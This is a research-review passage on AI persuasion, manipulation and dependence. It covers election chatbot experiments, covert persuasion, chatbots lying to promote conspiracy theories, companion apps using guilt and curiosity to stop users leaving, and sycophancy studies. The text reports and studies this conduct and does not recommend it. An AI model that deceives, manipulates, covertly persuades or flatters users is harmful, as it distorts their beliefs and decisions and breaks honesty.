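People hold opinions about presidential candidates more firmly than opinions about most policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US, supporters of Donald Trump moved almost four points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved up to ten points toward the other side, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Roughly one in ten people in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the US, changed their answer about how they would vote if the election were held that day.

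Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* reports that chatbots shifted people's views on legalizing psychedelic drugs, a less familiar question, by roughly 10 to 14 points. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that this was probably because the models learned from right-leaning material on the internet, which tends to be less accurate.

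The chatbots were better at winning over opponents than at making supporters more enthusiastic, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* similarly found that conversations with an AI made people less confident of their political views for up to 21 days, but that attempts to make them more confident failed. This makes sense if the chatbots persuade by providing information, since supporters have probably heard their own side's arguments already. It also suggests that a chatbot could more easily make people doubt a leader than make them devoted to one.

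Chatbots can also persuade people more than campaign advertising does. Chen and colleagues found that a short video raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state tuition fees by 13.5 percentage points, while AI conversations raised it by 20.3. But video advertisements have much less effect on votes. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which they shifted vote choice by 0.7 points, which could have been chance. A chatbot's effect on opinions about tuition fees is therefore a poor guide to its possible effect on an election.

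These effects fade, though not completely. About a third of the effect in the US election experiment remained after a month. In the 2025 experiments on British policy, 36 to 42% remained. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked to debaters, canvassers and AI models five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was the effect of the AI or the humans on donations.

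If an effect shrank to about 40% of its size every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months. These results come from different models and questions, but together they suggest that most of the change disappears quickly and a small part lasts.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these people had agreed to discuss the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who hadn't, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

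Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views differ, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. The share of supporters shifted by 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. Someone who started in the exact middle of the range of opinion would end up ahead of about 51% of people after the covert argument and 64% after the open conversation.

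Both results can be true, because the open conversation measures how arguments affect someone who is paying attention to them, while the covert chatbot's result also depends on whether the arguments reached the person. Someone who spent eight weeks asking for recipes and spreadsheet help would have seen little or nothing about economic policy. The average effect would be the same if one user in ten had the equivalent of an open conversation and the other nine saw nothing about the subject.

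When the topic did come up, the user probably wanted something other than a discussion of its merits. A student who needs three paragraphs on tariffs, for example, may not stop to consider whether tariffs are a good idea. Users could also change the subject, and over eight weeks they heard from friends, newspapers and politicians, who have no chance to respond to the chatbot during a 15-minute experiment.

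The difference may be partly due to effects fading over time. If the effect of the open conversation shrank as much as the AI's effect did in the follow-up to the debating experiments, it would be about 0.05 standard deviations by then, not far above the covert result.

Covert influence can work better when the topic is certain to come up. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes experiments in which 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with help from an AI that researchers had set to favor one side. The task made everyone think about the issue, and the AI supplied some of the ideas. The writers' own views moved toward the side the AI favored.

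### Why the effect looks smaller outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and in foreign propaganda, and found almost none. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost badly. They also did worse than the polls had predicted, whereas a late wave of persuasion should have helped them beat the polls.

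This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and a video of an opponent defacing a Bible has little in common with a patient conversation full of facts. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, many of the scenes were too absurd to believe. Foreign accounts mostly attracted attention from one another, though experts warned that some operations may have gone undetected.

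Campaigns' use of chatbots to text voters more closely resembles the experiments. One Democratic firm told CBS News that it had sent over three million texts, which led to about 35,000 conversations (CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the voters contacted replied.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. The two multiply:

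overall effect = share of people who receive the message × effect on those who do

About 1.2% of the Democratic firm's texts led to a conversation. If every conversation had been as effective as the open one in the eight-week experiment, the overall effect would be 1.2% of 21 points, or about a quarter of a point. That is roughly one changed mind for every 400 texts, before any of the effect fades. An effect of this size could decide a very close race, but a human canvasser who got people to listen could do the same.

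The cost of reaching people also offsets much of the money AI saves. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 through ordinary campaigning. Some people may not want to hear from a machine. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them, and found that they responded less favorably if it used AI and also if it tried to persuade them.

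Tadepalli and Simon conclude that persuasion is limited by the difficulty of getting people's attention, not of arguing well. Rand, who helped run the election experiments, also says it is hard to get people to engage, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for such studies probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The conspiracy experiments count against this, because belief fell even among the participants who had been most certain.

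Others expect the effects to grow. Sam Altman predicted in 2023 that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Chen and colleagues warn that as people come to rely on AI for political information, anyone who gained control of these systems could use them to persuade people on a large scale. Such a chatbot would already have the user's attention, because the user would have started the conversation.

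The eight-week experiment is the best test of this idea so far, and its small effect counts against the idea. But the experiment covered only one economic policy, and the chatbot discussed it only when the subject came up. A voter who asks a chatbot whom to vote for is paying attention and wants an answer, so may be easier to persuade. Ordinary chatbots may not sway such voters by accident, since *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found no measurable effect from models that weren't instructed to persuade. In that case, someone would have to instruct the chatbot to persuade, or an AI would need its own reasons to do so.

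The largest unknown is whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If each persuasive conversation produced a lasting shift of two points, and the shifts added up, ten conversations would move a person's opinion by 20 points. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test this, and people may well stop responding to arguments they have already heard. So far, the evidence favors Tadepalli and Simon on elections and social media, but it doesn't show what happens when people regularly ask an AI what to think.

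### Chatbot persuasion on the five tests

| Test | One open conversation | Eight weeks of covert argument |
|---|---|---|
| Specific? | Yes, it promotes a chosen opinion | Yes |
| Reliable? | No, about half of opponents still don't agree | No, about 1 percentage point |
| Overrides resistance? | No, people can disagree or leave | No |
| Lasting? | A little, about 14% after five to ten months | Not shown |
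| Hidden? | No need, since it works in the open | Yes, by design |

Of the methods covered in this report, chatbots are the best at targeting a specific opinion. A chatbot can argue for raising the minimum wage with one person and against raising it with the next, while an electrode cannot give anyone a chosen opinion on the subject.

Chatbots do worst at overcoming resistance, though experiments have tested this only indirectly. Believers in conspiracy theories changed their minds about as much when they thought they were in a debate as when they didn't, so being on guard did not protect them much. But they were free to reject every argument, and most kept their belief. No experiment has paid people to keep an opinion and then measured how many changed it anyway.

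Knowing that an argument comes from a machine makes little difference to how persuasive it is. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a study in which AI-written messages raised support for various policies by nearly 10 percentage points, whether they were labeled as written by an AI or a human expert. Most people believed the label, but it gave them no reason to think the arguments were wrong.

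In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. It persuaded them less when they had first been warned that it was biased against their party. But warnings did not protect the people who wrote about the death penalty with a biased assistant, perhaps because people find it harder to reject a sentence once they have put it in their own essay.

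## Manipulation and how it differs from persuasion

A chatbot that changes someone's mind with good evidence has persuaded them. If it makes the evidence up, most people would say it has done something worse, even if the person's opinion changes just as much. People usually call this manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what the word covers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) starts with an example in which Irving has failed to persuade Tonya by giving her reasons. He could still exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgment. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation, so a good definition should include them and leave out honest advice.

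### Three definitions

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits misdirection and most lies, but not a teenager's nagging for a new phone, because the parents know what the teenager is doing and why. Guilt trips and peer pressure are often just as obvious.

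Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising was supposed to do. Taken literally, this leaves out everything Irving might try, because Tonya still thinks about her choice. A looser version, which counts any influence that isn't a reason, is too broad, since it would include wearing a suit to a job interview or showing someone a graphic warning about smoking. In Massimo Renzo's more convincing version, the manipulator uses the target's reasoning and misdirects it. The victim of a con, for example, may reason perfectly well from what the con man has told him.

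Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia article, treats manipulation as trickery. On his account, a belief should be true and an emotion should suit the situation, and a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs or emotions fall short of these standards. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago makes Othello falsely believe that his wife is unfaithful and feel unjustified jealousy. Nagging is a problem for this account too, because the teenager's parents may not believe or feel anything mistaken. Noggle answers that they make a different mistake when they give in, which is to act against their own better judgment.

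Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. He thinks it is a matter of degree, with clear cases at one end and no sharp boundary.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

Noggle's account of manipulation requires intent, as Werner (2024) explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, and so does Renzo's. The hidden-influence definition mostly concerns what the target can notice, although Susser and his co-authors write of "imposing" an influence, which suggests intent. Defining manipulation as bypassing reason doesn't require intent, since an accident could also bypass someone's reason.

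Some philosophers think manipulation doesn't require full intent. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want a person to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Michael Klenk thinks manipulators are careless about whether their influence gives the other person a real reason to act.

The difference matters for AI. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep people in the app for as long as possible, and the chatbot learns that sounding hurt keeps them there. Nobody at the company chose this tactic. On Noggle's account, the chatbot is manipulating its users only if it has intentions of its own, which is hard to establish. On Klenk's, it is manipulating them whether or not it has intentions, because nothing in its training checked how it kept them in the app.

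The effect on a user who stays in the app is the same whether the tactic was intended or is a habit left over from training. Intent matters more for predicting what happens next, because someone who wants a particular result will try another tactic when the first one fails, while a trained habit may just repeat.

### Promoting conspiracy theories

Thomas Costello, whose earlier experiments used a chatbot to talk people out of conspiracy theories, has also tested whether one could talk people into them. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. In most versions, its instructions allowed it to lie. The participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

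| Chatbot | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory, in points | Fall when it argued against, in points | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

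Overall, the chatbots that could lie were about as good at spreading false theories as at correcting them. OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference, because the standard model promoted the theory in 97% of conversations when instructed to. But GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points.

Although the averages don't show it, large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. A chatbot could make many people think that a theory might be true, but it seldom turned them into firm believers.

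When the chatbot lies, it is manipulating people by all three definitions. They can't check its claims while they chat, they reason from false evidence, and they end up with less accurate beliefs.

### True but one-sided facts

The third row of the table is harder to classify under the definitions. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect by about two thirds, partly because it didn't really argue for the theory in 15% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points in those. In the rest, GPT-4o still made people more confident in theories that were nearly all false. Even when it was allowed to lie, the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points.

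Paltering means misleading people with true statements. A chatbot arguing that the Moon landings were fake could truthfully say that the astronauts' photographs show no stars and that NASA erased its original recordings of the first moonwalk. It would only have to leave out that a camera set for bright sunlight can't pick up stars, and that other recordings of the broadcast survive.

The user in this case can see every fact the chatbot gives her and where the argument is going, but not what the chatbot has left out. That makes the influence partly hidden, and it is trickery if she ends up believing something false. Lawyers also leave out whatever hurts their case, but a jury knows this and hears from the other side. So a chatbot that gives one-sided facts about the minimum wage is closer to a lawyer than to Iago if the user knows it is taking a side, but it is manipulating her if she thinks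 she is getting a balanced answer.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying goodbye. Two people then judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

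PolyBuzz used a manipulative tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. The average was 31% across all six apps and 37% without Flourish. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included sounding abandoned, hinting at something the user would miss, and pretending to hold the user back by force. The results can't show whether the companies designed these replies or the models learned them from human dialogue.

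De Freitas and his co-authors tested the tactics by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. When the companion wrote "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", they stayed for 42 seconds. The most effective reply was a hint that the companion had one more thing to say. People who got it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.2 after the neutral reply.

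Guilt doesn't seem to explain even the effect of the needy message. The extra messages were linked to the curiosity and anger people reported, not to guilt or enjoyment. Some people stayed only to tell the chatbot off, and one wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". But these people had only just started talking to the companion, and someone who has talked to one every night for a year may feel guiltier about leaving.

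The needy message is clearly an attempt at manipulation in the ordinary sense, though it hides very little. The trickery account fits it best, because the message encourages people to feel guilty about closing an app.

### Slanted summaries that nobody asked for

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether AI-written text can influence readers without aiming to persuade them. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some people read text from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which was instructed to write as a historian and teacher, or from a liberal or a conservative point of view. All the summaries were factually accurate. The readers then gave their opinions on related questions,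 such as whether strikes are appropriate.

On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after the ordinary GPT-4o summaries. It was 3.67 after the deliberately liberal summaries and 3.36 after the deliberately conservative ones. Compared with Wikipedia, the ordinary summaries, which nobody had asked GPT-4o to slant, raised the average about half as much as the deliberately liberal ones.

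The shift of 0.1 equals 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. It was too small to detect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The comparison also can't show which text was neutral, because Wikipedia may have a slant of its own.

Karell says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects are modest but could compound if someone often uses chatbots to look up facts. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* offers some support for this, reporting that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI become more biased themselves. However, the chatbot that secretly argued about economic policy for eight weeks hardly changed its users' views, even though it was meant to.

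Readers would find this slant very hard to notice, so it fits the hidden-influence definition better than the guilt trip does. But nobody intended it, and a slightly more liberal opinion on strikes isn't a mistake. "Bias" is probably a better word than "manipulation", unless the developer knows about the slant and keeps it because it is useful.

| Case | Hidden? | Leads reasoning astray? | Causes a faulty belief or feeling? | Intended? |
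|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying for a conspiracy theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by whoever wrote the instructions |
| True but one-sided facts | Only what is left out | Often | If the conclusion is false | Usually |
| Guilt at goodbye | No | It tries to | It tries to | Unclear |
| Ordinary summaries | Yes | Slightly | Not clearly | No |

### Whether manipulative tactics work better than argument

The largest test so far gives little support to the idea that a chatbot has more influence when it manipulates than when it only argues, as we would expect if manipulation were a step toward control. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments on public policy, investments and food supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

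One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. A second group talked to the same model when it had a secret goal but instructions not to deceive them. A third group read cards with one-sided information instead of talking to a chatbot. Afterward, people could sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or give up part of a bonus for a donation, an investment or a supplement. The charities and products were invented, but people didn't know that until the end.

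In the policy experiments, another AI judged that 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was instructed to manipulate, and 8.8% when it wasn't. Both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, with no detectable difference between them. In the investment experiments, the manipulative version did better on one of four measures. In the supplement experiments, however, only the manipulative version beat the cards at getting people to switch sides.

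Replies that appealed to guilt or fear were associated with smaller changes of mind, while those that disparaged other people or raised doubts about the person's surroundings were associated with larger ones. This doesn't prove that guilt backfires, because the model may have used it when someone was already resisting. But the finding is consistent with the evidence from companion apps, where the needy message was among the least effective.

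The participants had no history with the chatbot and little at stake. The experiments didn't cover companionship or romance, where emotional tactics might work better. Ethics rules also prevent researchers from testing whether a chatbot can talk someone into serious harm.

### Warnings and assistants that are always wrong

People might protect themselves by learning which assistants to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this on American university students. The students answered 30 puzzles about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the puzzles with an AI assistant. On the first four, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

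| Fifth puzzle | Did students learn the right answers as they went? | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been right | Persuaded by one that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers trusted the bad assistant much less than the good one. Students who didn't learn them trusted the two about equally (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). In the first two experiments, the instructions warned students that the assistant might be wrong and told them to think critically. This warning clearly wasn't enough, but because every student got it, the results can't show how much it helped.

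The students showed some judgment. On the first puzzle, before the assistant had a track record, they were more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. But they had no good way to judge an assistant on questions they couldn't answer themselves, which are the questions people usually ask.

The labels and warnings in the persuasion experiments had mixed results too, but specific corrections work better. After the conspiracy experiments, people who had heard a chatbot argue for a theory were told that it had misled them, then had a second conversation that rebutted each of its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered their belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. However, the correction came within minutes, from researchers who had a record of every lie. A real manipulator wouldn't issue a correction, and there may be nobody else who knows what a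 chatbot said in private.

### What the European Union bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

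According to one of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't rules themselves, significant harm includes important damage to physical or mental health or to a person's finances. The same recital states that machine-brain interfaces could make manipulation easier because they allow more control over the stimuli a person receives. The Act therefore treats a brain implant as one more way to manipulate someone and has no separate ban on direct neural control.

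The law doesn't fully settle whether manipulation has to be intentional. It covers systems with either the objective or "the effect" of distorting behavior, and the recital says that nobody needs to have intended the harm. But the word "purposefully" leaves room to argue about whether the law covers a tactic that a chatbot learned without anyone choosing it.

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break it have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement falls mainly to national authorities, and the requirement of significant harm makes violations hard to prove. Keeping someone in a companion app for an extra minute would hardly qualify, and a slanted history summary almost certainly wouldn't, but months of pressure on a lonely user might. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately counted smaller harms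 in their experiments, partly because small harms to millions of people can add up to a large harm to society.

### How close manipulation comes to control

Manipulation resembles control most when people don't object to it. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the companion's replies to a goodbye and asked how likely they would be to stop using such an app, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the needy one, and 74 when the companion pretended to grab the user's arm. After the hint about one more thing to say, the tactic that kept people longest, it was 43, about the same as after the neutral reply. People rated the hint as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but it apparently didn't put them off.

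Even so, that tactic prolonged the conversation by about 80 seconds. Many of the people who kept writing after any of the manipulative replies were just being polite, and about three quarters said again that they were leaving.

False beliefs don't reliably lead to action either. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, but the share of people willing to post in favor of the theory rose by only about 9 percentage points, and that rise could have been chance. When chatbots argued against the theories, that share fell by 24 points. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they half believe, so a lying chatbot would be less useful for starting a movement than the change in belief suggests.

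People also differ in how easily an AI can influence them. Those who trusted AI more were easier to sway in either direction, while frequent users and more educated people were somewhat harder to sway. A manipulator who could pick the right targets would do better than these averages, but would still have to hide the deception from them, because a lie loses most of its effect once the person learns that it is one. The cheeseburger implant, by contrast, would work even on a customer who knew all about it.

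## Dependence on AI and delusions involving chatbots

An AI can influence people without persuading them or lying to them, because some people ask it what to do and then do it. A woman might let a chatbot decide what she writes to her ex-husband, whether she takes a job and which friends she stops seeing. The chatbot may have this influence over her without having any goal of its own.

### Reliance, deference, loss of skill and dependence

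People use "dependence" for several different things, some of them harmless. A driver who uses satellite navigation relies on it. She defers to it if she takes the turn it suggests when she would have chosen another. If she can no longer read a map after ten years, she has lost a skill. She is dependent only if she can't get home, or is afraid to try, when her phone runs out of power.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. They give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still get where they want to go with GPS. Deference isn't always harmful either, since children defer to their parents and some adults willingly submit to other people's authority.

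The example assumes that the GPS gives the right position. If someone tampered with the signal, a captain who can still use the stars might notice, while one who can't might sail onto the rocks. Similarly, a person who has stopped forming their own opinions of other people may do well enough with an honest chatbot, but would have little protection against a dishonest one.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

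Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest.

The ratings covered three kinds of distortion. The team illustrates them with a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could distort her beliefs by telling her that the forest is only scrubland. It could distort her value judgments by pressing her to put the economy ahead of a forest she cares about. It could distort her actions if she was short of time and let it write a public comment that didn't reflect her position.

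A chat log seldom shows what someone values, so the team mostly rated the potential for distortion. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The figures for value judgments and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

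In some of these conversations, people asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and used them with little or no change. Claude also supplied the emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Other users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, though some of this was role-play. The most dependent users asked questions such as whether to shower or eat first, and became distressed when they were about to hit their message limit.

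Users usually asked for this kind of help, and few pushed back against what they got. Where beliefs were at risk, the most common reason was sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Claude rarely made up a false story and much more often confirmed one the user already suspected, such as that family members or the police were watching them.

The team also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, the user had typically sent a message Claude wrote and then regretted it, often because it didn't sound like them. These signs were more common when the user was strongly attached to the AI or treated it as an authority.

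In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user had adopted a false belief. Users rated conversations well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, so people seem to object mainly when they notice that something has gone wrong.

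This matters for training, because developers use people's ratings to teach models what to say. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard preference model, which predicts the responses people will favor and is used to train chatbots. It did little to encourage disempowering responses, but it didn't discourage them either. Among the rated conversations, those with potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The team can't say whether this was due to new models, a change in who leaves ratings or people becoming more willing to confide in an AI.

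### What chat logs cannot show

Each log covers one conversation, so the researchers couldn't see what the person did afterward or whether a friend talked them out of it. They also couldn't know what the person would have done without Claude. A man who sends his ex-girlfriend a regrettable message written by an AI might have written a worse one himself. Some people will have regretted following advice without going back to tell the chatbot, so the figures for actual distortion may be too low.

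The figures for severe potential could also be too high. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, and that agreement is weak evidence of its accuracy on rare cases. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. The results cover only Claude, and other chatbots may do better or worse.

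Even a low rate produces large numbers when enough people use a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues assume one that has 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

| What the conversation contains | Share of conversations | Conversations per day at that scale |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
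| Signs that the user acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Signs that the user is severely vulnerable | About 1 in 300 | About 300,000 |

These are counts of conversations rather than people. At 76,000 a day, there would be about 28 million severe cases a year, which could mean 28 million people once each or 280,000 people a hundred times each. This would be a small nuisance for many people in the first case and a serious problem for fewer people in the second. A study of single conversations can't show which is closer to the truth, although the people who asked an AI about every meal presumably did so repeatedly.

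### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Experiments can show how sycophancy affects people, because researchers can decide who gets the flattering chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 AI models Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had said they were. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

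The team then had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot. People given a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people whose chatbot didn't flatter them, and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In a similar experiment with imaginary conflicts, it made no difference whether people thought the reply came from a human or an AI. These results reflect what people intended just after the conversation, and some may have apologized later anyway.

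In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some talked about personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and others had no AI. By the end, users of the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral AI.

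That difference is only about three points on a 100-point scale, and the sycophantic AI's users spent as much time with other people as before. But the AI in this experiment forgot everything after each conversation, yet people felt it understood them better as the weeks went on. A chatbot that remembers its users might have a stronger effect. In another of the team's experiments, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

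### Companionship and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on emotional dependence, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or roughly 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

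People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes. This could mean that heavy use makes people lonely, or that lonely people use chatbots heavily. Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so it can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes another four-week experiment, which found a clearer effect. The researchers adjusted activity inside the model to control how strongly it sought or avoided a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking versions increased every measure of attachment. The effect was strongest at a moderate setting, so an AI that is too eager may put people off. Attachment is not the same as harm, but the experiment shows that a developer can deliberately increase it. Companion apps that pressure users not to say goodbye attempt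 something similar in a cruder way.

The evidence on longer-term effects comes from surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion app Character.AI for about a year. People who used it more for companionship later had lower well-being, and less contact with other people seemed to explain the link. Of the 1,182 people who took the first survey, only 439 took the second. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully rule out that something else, such as a divorce, led people both to seek company from an AI and to become less happy.

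Chatbots can also help people with mental health problems. In a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues, symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders fell more among people who used a chatbot designed for therapy than among people on a waiting list.

### Thinking skills

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on thinking skills, with 1,222 people in total, that gave some people an AI and then took it away. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5 and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who never had it, and they skipped problems nearly twice as often.

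This comparison was flawed because the team had excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the 12 problems, and the AI could have helped less able people meet that threshold. In a second experiment, the team fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In an experiment on reading comprehension, people also performed worse after the AI was removed.

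How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people who never had an AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may already have been less motivated. Participants also weren't paid more for solving more problems, so they may have been more tempted to give up than they would be in an exam.

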